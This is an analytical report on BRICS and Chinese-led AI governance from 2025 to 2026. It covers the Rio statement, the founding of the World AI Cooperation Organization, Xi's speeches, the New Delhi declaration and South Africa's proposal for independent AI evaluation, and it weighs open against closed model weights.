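| Agree on standards with broad consensus | "Interoperable standards and protocols" from "consensus-based processes" | Accepted as a method, with no standard agreed |
| Make AI secure, reliable, controllable and equitable | Safety, security and reliability, human oversight, and fair access | Mostly accepted, but without the word "controllable" |

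The members weakened the request for joint risk prevention more than any other. They agreed to act collectively against criminals and other malicious users, whom every government opposes. Accidents and loss of control fall under the broader sentence on immediate and long-term risks. In that sentence, the leaders said countries must act "collectively" but in accordance with their own policies and security considerations, so each government can decide what to do and what to tell the others. China may have been content with this, because it had asked for respect for national differences in its 2023 initiative.

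The statement reflects Xi's call for consensus more clearly. That call set few limits on anyone, since the leaders agreed on how countries should write standards but did not start writing one. This work can be slow. According to the general declaration, BRICS standards bodies were still negotiating a basic memorandum on cooperation, which did not specifically concern AI.

Almost two years after Xi announced the study group, the council of its host institute had adopted terms of reference, and members had nominated a chair and vice-chairs. The leaders looked forward to "concrete outcomes", which suggests that they had not yet seen many. They gave the group no role in carrying out the new guidelines.

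The members added far more than they removed. Xi's passage did not mention copyright, the environment, workers, education, cultural diversity or bias. Brazil's influence is easiest to trace in the warnings about disinformation, bias and concentrated power, because Lula or his government had raised them in February. The rest is harder to attribute, and bias, privacy and employment were already in the Beijing Declaration of 2022.

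China helped to shape the statement, and its preferences are visible in the passages on open source, supply chains and the equal right of all countries to develop AI. But the leaders cited UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI as an example of a good framework. They did not mention China's Global AI Governance Initiative or use Xi's slogan about a community with a shared future.

### A counterweight to Western rules?

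Many supporters see the statement as an answer to rules written by rich countries. Cardoso (2025) explains in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* that the guidelines were meant to shape the group's common position in talks with the countries that lead in AI. Jiang argues more broadly that countries outside groups such as the G7 and the European Union may have to follow rules they had no part in writing. The G7 began its own process on AI rules in 2023, and companies often apply European Union law worldwide because they want to sell in Europe. Jiang also cites an Atlantic Council finding that the United States holds at least half of the votes in 11 of 39 international standards organisations.

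BRICS leaders differed from the Freedom Online Coalition on who should make decisions about AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Focus*, by Rodrigues, Pigatto and Nóvoa of Data Privacy Brasil, compares the BRICS statement with a declaration the coalition issued at about the same time. The coalition has 42 member governments, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and no BRICS members. Its declaration centred on human rights and named tools such as risk assessments and due diligence by companies, while BRICS leaders put more weight on sovereignty and development. On false information, BRICS leaders gave public institutions a more active role in monitoring and correcting content, while the coalition was more concerned with protecting free expression.

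The BRICS leaders and the coalition differ less over civil society than it first appears. The leaders promised close cooperation with companies, researchers and civil society, but described the role of governments as "fundamental and leading". The coalition went further by naming forums where such groups already take part.

The content of the rules overlaps much more. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that both groups want a global effort and support the UN's role. The UNESCO recommendation that BRICS leaders praised was adopted in 2021 by states that included Britain and the members of the European Union. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight, transparency and action against bias for high-risk systems. The larger practical difference is that companies can be fined for breaking the European law, while no one can enforce the BRICS guidelines.

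Some BRICS members have also built European ideas into their own laws. Jiang notes that India's 2023 data protection act draws on the rights in the European Union's data law, and that Brazil has to work within both its own data law and the European one. So when BRICS leaders asked for data governance that respects "applicable legal frameworks", they were partly asking their members to apply rules with European roots.

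Technology ties some members to the West more closely than law does. According to Jiang, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates depend heavily on Western AI technology. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the Biden administration required G42 to remove equipment from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. The following year the United Arab Emirates joined China in supporting "technological autonomy" in Rio, while G42, its leading AI company, was running on American cloud services.

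## The World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2025 to July 2026

On 26 July 2025, twenty days after BRICS leaders adopted their AI statement in Rio, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Within a year, China and more than two dozen other governments had signed a treaty to found it. Before that, other states had answered China's requests on AI with political promises. Chinese officials have described the organization's aims at length but have said much less about how it will make decisions, who will pay for it, or whether it could do anything about an unsafe AI system.

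### Li Qiang's proposal

Li spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference, the annual Shanghai event to which Xi had sent a letter in 2018. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), the government wanted AI development and governance to be open, inclusive and equitable. Li also warned that a few countries and companies could monopolise AI, much as President Lula had warned the BRICS negotiators in February.

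Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, was the first to indicate what the organization would do. He said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. At the same conference Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate who has often warned about advanced AI, supported an international consortium to deal with emerging risks. That consortium would need, above all, the few countries that build the most capable systems, while the organization Ma described could start without them.

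The proposal also went further than China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which had only supported discussions at the UN about an international institution for AI. The organization Li proposed became an independent body outside the UN system.

### Safety in the action plan

The conference published the Global AI Governance Action Plan on the same day. Only one of its thirteen points is mainly about safety, but that point is more practical than most of what Chinese leaders had said abroad. It calls for timely assessments of AI's risks, countermeasures for each one, and a system of testing and evaluation graded by risk. It also calls for developers to make their systems easier to interpret and follow secure development practices, and for governments to be able to trace AI services, which would help them find out who had misused one.

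Much of this was already in the 2023 initiative. The plan mainly added a call for countries to share information about AI safety risks and threats, and to prepare emergency responses. This was much more specific than Xi's request in Johannesburg, where he had asked for more exchange of information without saying what kind.

Suppose testers in Brazil discover that a popular open-weight model gives workable instructions for attacking a power grid. If they warn other governments quickly, those governments can alert their grid operators and press hosting companies to withdraw the model. For that to work, governments would first have to agree on several things the action plan leaves unsettled: which discoveries to report, to whom, how fast, and how to keep the details from criminals. The plan also doesn't settle how governments would establish the trust they need to share such warnings, since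 a spy agency could exploit the flaw before anyone fixed it.

Under the plan, national standards bodies would work on safety, industry and ethics standards through existing international organizations. These are the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and ISO and IEC, the two main international organizations for industrial and electrical standards. Ma also wanted the new organization to draft guidelines, but China did not explain how these would fit with the standards work.

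### From Gyeongju to the signing

President Xi himself took up Li's proposal on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). He said China hoped to work with others through the organization on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to make AI a public good for the international community.

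APEC has 21 members, including the United States, Japan and Australia, so Xi was also addressing countries outside the Global South. Besides China, the APEC members known to have signed the agreement by the end of July 2026 are Russia, Indonesia, Vietnam and Brunei.

Preparations took most of a year. On 17 June 2026, at a press conference on a government white paper about global governance, Chinese officials said they were accelerating the work. According to CGTN (2026), they said China was founding the organization to practise multilateralism and to respond to the Global South's call to close the gap in digital technology and AI, and neither reason concerns the dangers of AI.

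### Who signed

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the next World AI Conference opened. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed, including deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. Russia sent Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to President Putin, and Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also attended.

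Sources disagree on whether the 29 include China. Ng and Chan (2026) of the Associated Press write in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that 29 countries signed "with China", which would make thirty. Sostav, a Russian trade publication, counts Russia, China and 27 others. Later figures fit the Associated Press count better. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the number of founding members at 38, which is 29 plus eight plus China. If China was already one of the 29, another country must have joined with little publicity.

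The table combines several partial lists. Six of the names come from *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a body for communications authorities in the former Soviet countries. The foreign ministry's account of the ceremony adds China, Indonesia, Laos and Pakistan. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil, along with a count by region.

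| When and where | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 16 July, Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, among others |
| 16 July, Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| 16 July, Latin America | Cuba, Venezuela and, by one account, Brazil |
| 16 July, Africa | Ten countries |
| 30 and 31 July | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |

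Brazil's membership would matter most, since Brazil wrote much of the Rio statement, but it is the least certain. The Chinese foreign ministry singled out five countries, and Brazil was not among them. This is weak evidence against Brazil's membership, because the ministry may have chosen the five by the rank of the people they sent.

The United States, Canada and Australia stayed out. The July signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), and the count by region suggests that few, if any, were members of the European Union. None of these accounts mentions India, and reporters are unlikely to have overlooked it if it had signed. By contrast, Britain, France, Germany and India were all founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2015.

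Many governments that attended the Shanghai conference did not sign at once. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations were there, more than three times the number of signatures. Among BRICS members, China, Russia, Indonesia and Iran had clearly signed by the end of July. Xi was still inviting the others to join when the group met in New Delhi in September.

### What the agreement contains

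Official accounts describe the agreement but do not reproduce it. The fullest, a Xinhua report of 19 July, lists its subjects as purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, but explains only the purposes and functions. If any government has published the full text, it is most likely on Russia's official legal portal, where the Russian government publishes its orders on treaties.

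| Subject | What officials have made known | What their accounts omit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | International cooperation on AI and its governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" | How to tell whether this is happening |
| Functions | Harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, supporting open source | Whether members must adopt the standards |
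| Organs | A seat in Shanghai and a chapter on structure | Which bodies exist and who leads them |
| Voting | Sovereign equality and consultation among members | Whether one member can block a decision |
| Funding | Nothing | Members' contributions and China's share |
| Entry into force | China has ratified and Russia has accepted | How many countries must do so |
| United Nations | Respect for the UN Charter and a plan to explore cooperation | Any formal link |
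| Power over safety | None | Whether any exists |

The gaps on voting and funding matter because China is both founder and host. If China pays most of the budget and members decide by majority, it could have great influence over the organization's work. A consensus rule would protect small members from that influence, but would also let any government block a safety standard it opposed.

The wording of the organization's stated purpose comes from China. At the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, Xi said that China's AI should develop in a beneficial, safe and fair direction (有益、安全、公平). Fifteen months later, governments from four continents accepted the same three words in a treaty. Like Xi's slogan of a shared future, the phrase imposes no specific duty.

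Xinhua's report lists three priorities for the organization. The first is capacity-building through training, joint research, and exchanges on policy and technology. The second is practical cooperation, in which the organization will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it and encourage them to build open-source projects together. The third is support for the UN, including its development goals and the Global Digital Compact. Safety is not one of the three. Ma had put work on guidelines first in 2025, but it was now one of several functions, and services to members came first.

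Matching supply and demand could bring a hospital in Tanzania software it would otherwise never find. It could also bring business to Chinese companies, which have more to sell than those of any other member. Whether the hospital gets a safe product depends on who checks it, and officials have not said that the organization will check products for safety.

They also have not mentioned powers to inspect laboratories, test models, collect accident reports or set limits on dangerous capabilities. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, visit nuclear sites to check that states keep their promises. The same Xinhua report calls the new organization a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says membership will not bring "unnecessary" constraints (不必要的约束和限制) on a country's AI development. The wording leaves room for necessary constraints, but the report does not name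 any.

Russian officials apparently did not think that the organization could bind their country. Under Russian law, parliament must ratify any treaty that makes an international organization's decisions legally binding on Russia, but Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin accepted this agreement by signing a government resolution, as Vesti, a Russian state news site, reported on 18 November 2026.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, had already opened an AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Its parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Shanghai agreement, by contrast, creates an organization and, judging by the official accounts, gives governments few duties.

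Harmonised standards could still make AI safer. If members adopted a common test for medical software, for example, a country with no testers of its own could rely on another's results. The test's value would depend on what it covered. China's domestic tests cover political content as well as dangerous capabilities, and other members might want to test for only one of these.

Xi announced the organization's establishment on 17 July, but it did not begin work that month. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement only on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify, and still spoke of the process of setting the organization up (筹建进程). Under Mishustin's resolution, Russia's foreign ministry is to notify the Chinese government of Russia's acceptance, so China probably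 keeps the official record of who has joined.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the conference on 17 July by discussing AI at greater length and more specifically than he had to BRICS in 2023. He called the new organization "a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South", according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026), and said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not one country's solo performance.

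On safety, Xi asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control", a phrase he had not used in his Johannesburg speech. He also named misuse and malicious use as dangers, and called for better laws and stronger systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Politburo had discussed almost the same three systems for China in April 2025, so Xi was now recommending a domestic policy to other countries. He did not say whether national systems should be connected, or whether a government that detected a danger must warn its neighbours.

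Xi wanted countries to work through the UN to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to form a consensus-based global framework "at an early date". Unlike in Johannesburg, he clearly meant a consensus of all countries. But in Gyeongju he had linked the same three tasks to the new organization. The UN and the new organization could both have a role if members prepared proposals in Shanghai and took them to the UN, but Xi did not describe such an arrangement.

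A UN framework was also unlikely to come soon. The United States had rejected global governance of AI in February, and it could not be part of a consensus unless it changed its position. Most other countries could agree without it, but their agreement would leave out many of the companies building the most advanced systems.

Xi criticized export controls most sharply. He called on countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI and putting their own security above that of others. Ng and Chan describe this as a longstanding Chinese complaint and connect it with American-led restrictions that have kept advanced technology from China. In the 2023 initiative, China had attacked "exclusive groups" and coercive measures, and Xi was now challenging the national security argument usually used to justify them.

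Xi did not explain how to distinguish an overstretched security concern from a real one. A government that refuses to export a model that is very good at finding software flaws can say it is preventing malicious use, which Xi called for in the same speech. Countries that cannot buy the model may call the refusal overstretching. China cannot easily set an example of a narrower approach, because Xi's doctrine of "comprehensive national security" covers the economy, culture, data and AI.

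The speech also included a promise that China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Spread evenly over about 130 countries, that is fewer than eight places a year for each. The promise may not be entirely new, because Li had promised 200 training programmes in Rio, which would also provide 5,000 places if each took 25 people. China has not said whether the two promises overlap.

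Xi also promised to promote the use of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning tool that uses AI, in 30 countries. Early warnings of storms and floods save lives, and outsiders can easily count the countries that receive the tool. But MAZU does not make AI itself safer. Neither do the application centres he promised to develop with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS. The centres may teach countries to test AI as well as use it, but Xi did not ask for that.

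The conference's high-level session ended with a chair's statement, which gave more prominence to capacity-building and to unequal access to resources and power. Like India's statement at the BRICS foreign ministers' meeting two months earlier, it required no signatures from the governments present.

### An answer to Pax Silica?

George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the Associated Press that the organization could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. The United States launched Pax Silica in late 2025 to strengthen cooperation with allies and partners on AI supply chains. Its signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India.

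The strongest version of this reading does not fit the dates, because Li proposed the organization in July 2025, months before Pax Silica existed. He may have been responding to earlier American policy, though. Three days before his speech, the Trump administration published its own AI action plan, which called for exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

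Chen's comparison is stronger as a description of what the two groups have become. None of the six Pax Silica signatories above is a known member of the Chinese-led organization. China and the United States are also both trying to become the preferred supplier of AI to other countries. On the day of Xi's speech, Ng and Chan reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-source model. They noted that developing countries often find Chinese models more affordable than American ones. An organization that promotes open source and matches buyers with suppliers would help such models spread.

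Pax Silica deals with who makes and controls the parts of the AI supply chain, while the Shanghai organization deals mostly with who gets to use the resulting AI. A country could have good reasons to join both, and China has tried to make that easy. The official account of the agreement says that membership does not affect cooperation with third parties. Indonesia had already joined the ministers' statement in Seoul, and signing in Shanghai did not require it to withdraw.

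Leaders of smaller states gave their own reasons for supporting the organization. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI, and that every state should be able to build its own digital infrastructure and institutions. He thought the organization could become a leading international institution on AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Tokayev was a guest at China's event and had reason to praise the organization, but his complaint applies to dependence on Chinese suppliers as much as on American ones.

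Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called AI a bridge for cooperation and not a source of geopolitical rivalry, and wanted an "open, multi-aligned architecture". Cambodia would gain if two powers competed for its business, but would lose if either made it choose between them. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, praised Xi's government for its foresight in proposing the organization. Neither speech shows whether the speaker's country had joined.

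### Competition with the United Nations

The organization may also compete with the UN, though less openly. Its work on capacity-building, policy dialogue and technical standards overlaps with what UN bodies already do. A poor country may have only two or three officials who follow AI, and a week in Shanghai leaves them less time for UN meetings in Geneva. In Rio, BRICS leaders had warned against such duplication, although they left room for other bodies.

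China would probably have more influence in the World AI Cooperation Organization than at the UN. China proposed the organization, hosts it in Shanghai and was the first to ratify, and the members so far include few of China's rivals. At the UN's first dialogue on AI, which ended nine days before the signing, China was one of more than 160 countries, and several of the others raised human rights. If members take their disagreements to the new organization instead of the UN, fewer governments will be present to object.

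China says the organization will strengthen the UN. Supporting the UN is one of the organization's three stated priorities, and Xi told the conference to pursue a global framework through the UN. Guterres seems to accept this, or at least did not dispute it in Shanghai. He called the organization a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, though in that initiative China had looked to the UN for an institution. He also said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". By November the organization had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the countries in the UN.

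The organization's effect on other countries will depend largely on where its members take their standards. If they submit drafts to the ISO or the International Telecommunication Union, countries outside the organization can amend them, and the work in Shanghai may give developing countries a stronger voice in bodies where they have had little. If members adopt standards among themselves and make them a condition of training, equipment or sales, other countries will face rules they had no part in writing, which was Xi's complaint about Western governments when he spoke in Johannesburg.

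## The New Delhi BRICS summit, September 2026

BRICS leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026, eight weeks after governments signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi, who had not attended the Rio summit, spoke on both days. He talked mainly about sharing AI and building with it, invited the other members to join the new organization, and promised them an open-source project that China would lead. South Africa made the most specific safety proposal. In their joint declaration, the leaders called for cooperation on AI but apparently took up none of Xi's plans.

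### The foreign ministers' text of May 2026

The wording on AI was largely ready four months earlier, when the foreign ministers met in the same city during the American and Israeli war on Iran. According to India's World, Iran's foreign minister accused the United Arab Emirates, a fellow member, of "direct involvement in the aggression". The Emirati representative rejected the charge and accused Iran of trying to justify terrorist attacks on Gulf states. After that, the ministers could not agree on a joint text, so India published a 63-paragraph chair's statement.

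Members attached two footnoted reservations to India's *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026), concerning Gaza and the Red Sea, but none to its paragraph on AI. In that paragraph, the ministers recognised that AI offers an "immense opportunity" for growth and development. They said countries should cooperate on making AI resources more accessible "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability", saving energy, advancing science, developing trustworthy technology, using AI for growth and "social good", and reducing potential risks.

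Most of that list comes from India's own AI summit in February. The summit's declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists democratising AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science and social empowerment among them. Each of these has a counterpart in the ministers' paragraph. BRICS therefore described AI more in the chair's terms than in those of Xi's 2023 initiative. However, the ministers added "safety", a word missing from the English text of the February declaration.

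They congratulated India on its summit and "acknowledged" the World AI Conference in Shanghai for its contribution to AI cooperation "for good and for all", a Chinese phrase. They did not mention the World AI Cooperation Organization, although China was two months from signing its founding agreement. In a separate paragraph on labour, they recognised that AI could displace workers and increase inequality.

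The ministers also committed to implement the leaders' statement on AI from Rio. This is a firmer promise than any in the statement itself, which offered guidelines and left each country to apply them. But the ministers did not assign the work to a particular body or set a date, and the chair's statement is India's summary of the meeting, not a text that all the members adopted.

### Xi's two speeches

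On 12 September Xi discussed AI under the heading of innovation. He asked BRICS countries to "seize the initiative", cooperate more on AI and encourage open source, according to Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS world's most influential platform for emerging markets cooperation* (2026). He mentioned a Chinese initiative for using AI in "new industrialization" and offered to work with other members on research, applications and supply chains.

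He also said BRICS countries were welcome to "actively participate" in the World AI Cooperation Organization. Four members, including China, had clearly signed by then, so he was mainly addressing India, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and the Gulf members.

Later in the same speech, Xi called for BRICS to lead global governance in "emerging domains". According to Xinhua, his examples were cyberspace, outer space and the deep sea. The omission of AI is surprising because China had been asking for rules on it for three years, but he may have been saving the subject for the next day.

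Xi did return to the subject on 13 September, in a passage on global challenges that also covered security and the climate. In *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*, Xi (2026) asked Global South countries to develop AI "for the positive and for good", and to "work faster to evolve a consensus-based global AI governance framework". The Chinese text uses 广泛共识 ("broad consensus"), as the Johannesburg speech did. As in Shanghai in July, he called for a global framework, not one for BRICS alone.

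Xi did not say how to speed up the work. The Chinese phrase requires only broad consensus, so it would allow a framework that most countries supported but the United States rejected.

Xi's 13 September speech contains very little about danger. In Shanghai in July, he had named misuse as a threat and called for human control, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In Johannesburg he had at least asked BRICS to "jointly fend off risks". The full text of the September speech has only a general sentence on tackling "traditional and nontraditional security threats", which does not mention AI. According to one press summary, Xi stressed a balance between development and security in AI. He may have done so on the first day.

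Xi ended with five initiatives for BRICS, the first of them on AI. The other four concern trade and investment, a cloud platform for digital industry, smart factories, and the training of engineers. He mentioned standards only in the last two. China would help members develop "standards and norms" for smart manufacturing, and BRICS countries would recognise one another's standards for engineers. Neither proposal deals with the safety of AI models.

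As with the AI centre that Xi presented in Kazan, China can start the AI initiative without waiting for anyone's agreement.

### A community or a zone?

The English and Chinese texts of the first initiative differ. In the English text, China will be "a pioneer in establishing a BRICS AI open source community". The Chinese text, also released by Xinhua, has 开源专区, an open-source "zone". *Zhuanqu* (专区) means an area set aside for a purpose, and Chinese websites and shops often use it for a dedicated section. The usual Chinese word for a programming community is 社区, which Xi did not use. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) followed the Chinese text.

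An open-source community is a group of people who write, test and repair software together. It needs a licence that lets members reuse the work, a place to discuss changes, and rules on who approves them. If engineers from Brazil and Egypt could approve changes, they would gain some control over the technology. They might add test questions in Portuguese or Arabic, or insist that the group fix a fault before the next release.

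A zone would require less of the other members. China could open a BRICS section on an existing download site, fill it with Chinese models and manuals, and let members take what they need. This would be quick, and it would help a ministry that wants to run a model on its own computers but has no engineers to improve it. But users would have no say in what China put there or how the models behaved. A zone could also be a physical district with offices and computing equipment, though Xi used a different term, 特殊经济区, for the special economic zones in his second initiative.

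Both versions could come true, since a download section can grow into a community once outsiders contribute. The Chinese wording is probably the better guide to what China has promised, because Chinese officials will work from it. In both versions, Xi also promised to support the development and use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and to hold seminars and training courses. He did not say who would host the project, which models it would include, or whether anyone would test them first.

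### The New Delhi Declaration

The leaders adopted their declaration on the first day, after negotiations over the differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates (Business Standard, *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus*, 2026). Their foreign ministers had failed to reach agreement in May.

The leaders seem to have kept close to the ministers' paragraph on AI. They recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and development, according to People's Daily Online's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). The ministers had written "immense opportunity". The leaders also called for international cooperation to keep AI safe, secure, inclusive and reliable, according to webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation on growth* (2026). The ministers had listed the same four qualities in the same order. Neither outlet reports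 a new AI institution, fund or deadline.

Three of the four qualities overlap with those in Xi's 2023 call for secure, reliable, controllable and equitable AI. "Controllable" is missing, as it was in Rio. The ministers' paragraph also doesn't mention human oversight, which the leaders had promised in Rio.

The ministers wrote of "international cooperation" and used the word "governance" only in the names of other documents and meetings, although Xi had asked for a governance framework. A government can cooperate on AI without accepting any rules, for example by sharing a dataset or holding a workshop.

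The Rio statement remains the fuller text on AI, because the New Delhi declaration was a general one that covered AI as one of its subjects. But the short 2026 passage does not cancel the Rio statement, which the ministers had promised to implement.

The Japan Times reported that the leaders did not explicitly endorse Xi's plans, according to a summary in BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S.*, and the other press accounts are consistent with this. For the open-source project, the timing is enough to explain the lack of endorsement, since the leaders had adopted the declaration by Saturday afternoon and Xi announced the project on Sunday morning. They could have endorsed it only if Chinese diplomats had negotiated it into the text before Xi made it public.

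The BRICS leaders did not mention the World AI Cooperation Organization, most likely because India objected or was expected to object. Supporting the organization would have required the consent of India, which is not known to be a member and has joined the American-led Pax Silica. Timing does not explain the omission, because several BRICS members had joined the organization in July. The leaders were also willing to praise a Chinese policy by name, since the Chinese version of their declaration, released by Xinhua, welcomes China's removal of tariffs for 53 African countries.

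The Chinese version also differs from the English in using Xi's foreign policy slogan. In Xinhua's Chinese text, the leaders want to build a 人类命运共同体 ("community with a shared future for mankind"), a phrase the English avoids. A Chinese reader would conclude that India had accepted the slogan, which it has resisted for years.

One of Xi's older requests made some progress outside the declaration when members signed an agreement in Bengaluru in July to work together on standardisation. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) calls the agreement the group's first collective step into international AI standards. It is probably the memorandum that BRICS standards bodies were still negotiating at the time of the Rio summit. Members can use it to coordinate their positions in the organisations that write standards, but they still have to agree on what a safe AI system is.

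### South Africa's proposal

President Cyril Ramaphosa told the summit that human governance must keep pace with AI. He proposed that BRICS set up "an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI", according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026), which quotes the South African Broadcasting Corporation. He wanted to support it with principles of "meaningful" human control, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that strengthen as AI becomes more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. He wanted the investment to be "simultaneous", so that poorer countries did not have to choose between safety and access.

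In an independent evaluation, someone other than the developer examines a model. The UN's scientific panel on AI summarises existing research, so a BRICS body that tested models itself would do something new. It would need access to the models, preferably before release, along with computing power and experts who are not paid by any developer.

Mandatory reporting would let one country learn from another's accidents. If an AI system in a Johannesburg hospital gave patients dangerous doses, for example, hospitals in São Paulo and Cairo that used the same system could switch it off. Under a voluntary scheme, the supplier would have a reason not to report the failure.

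The rule on capability would be light for a model that drafts letters and strict for one that can help design a pathogen. It resembles the risk thresholds that governments planned in Seoul in 2024. South Africa had endorsed none of the texts from Bletchley Park, Seoul and India's AI summit. Its proposal shows that a country can care about severe risks without endorsing such texts.

China had made related suggestions before the summit, so the table compares Ramaphosa's proposal with those as well as with Xi's speech.

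| Subject | Ramaphosa in New Delhi | Xi on 13 September | China's earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Independent scientific evaluation | Not mentioned | Testing graded by risk, with no independent tester specified |
| Human control | Principles of "meaningful" control | Not mentioned | AI "always under human control" |
| Incidents | Mandatory reports | Not mentioned | Sharing of information on risks, without a duty to report |
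| More powerful models | Safeguards that rise with capability | Not mentioned | Stricter management of higher risk classes |
| Access for poorer countries | Investment in their own AI capacity | Open source and training | Training, equipment and open source |
| Institution | A mechanism that BRICS sets up | None for safety | The UN and the Shanghai organization |

Ramaphosa's proposal is easier to check than China's. Outsiders could see whether BRICS had created an evaluation body and whether members' laws required reports, but would find it much harder to tell whether members were working "faster" on a framework. The published account of his remarks omits many details, however, including what counts as a serious incident, who would choose the evaluators and who would pay them.

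The duties would fall mostly on China, whose companies build the most capable models in the group. Beijing therefore has a reason to be cautious about such duties, while the members that import those models have a reason to ask for them. A BRICS mechanism would have no direct authority over American developers, but members could make evaluation a condition of selling AI in their countries. India's World puts the group at about 45 per cent of the world's population and 40 per cent of its output, adjusted for price differences, so a large company would find a shared condition hard to ignore.

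There is no sign that the other leaders took up the idea. They could have taken note of it without adopting it, as they did with a South African and Brazilian plan for an international panel on inequality, according to Xinhua's Chinese text of the declaration. But press accounts of the declaration's AI passage mention no similar sentence on evaluation.

### Can open models be safe?

Xi's open-source project could conflict with Ramaphosa's safeguards. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers set in training, can run the model, change it and pass it on. If the developer later finds that the model gives workable instructions for a weapon, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make people delete the old one. Users can also retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

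A closed model runs on its owner's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The owner can watch for misuse, block a customer or fix a fault for everyone at once. But the owner or its government can also raise the price or cut off a whole country, and outsiders have to trust what the owner says about the model. Russia and Iran, both under heavy Western sanctions, have particular reason to worry about this. A model that a government has already downloaded will keep working whatever happens to its relations with the supplier.

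Chinese experts often treat access to AI as the more urgent problem. Jiang Qingquan of Xiamen University of Technology told China Daily that global discussions had focused too narrowly on security risks. In his view, the Rio statement forces other countries to consider how everyone can get and use AI "before discussing its regulation".

That order makes sense for many uses. A country can let its schools try an AI tutor and write the rules once teachers have seen what goes wrong. It makes less sense for a model that could help criminals or terrorists, because by the time governments agree on a rule, there will be copies they can't control.

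Part of the disagreement is easy to miss because *anquan* has more than one meaning. The Chinese edition of a Fudan University study on BRICS and AI, by Jiang Tianjiao and colleagues, has a section on members' *anquan* needs (安全需求), whose heading defines the need as escaping developed countries' technological restraints and their monopoly on rules. Open weights improve *anquan* in that sense, because they make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers, but they can reduce it in the sense of preventing misuse. A promise that open source will strengthen *anquan* may therefore be true only in the first sense.

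Open weights also have safety benefits. A regulator can examine a model without asking the supplier's permission, test it in local languages and keep patients' data in the country. More people can also look for its flaws, as Fu Ying argued in Paris. Withholding a model achieves little if criminals can download an equally capable one elsewhere. The first release at a new level of capability therefore matters most, and independent testing would be most useful at that point.

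Official commentary around the time of the summit indicated that China should restrict access to the most powerful features of AI models, according to a summary from the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform. The summary does not identify the commentary, so it is evidence that the idea was under discussion in Beijing, not that it was policy.

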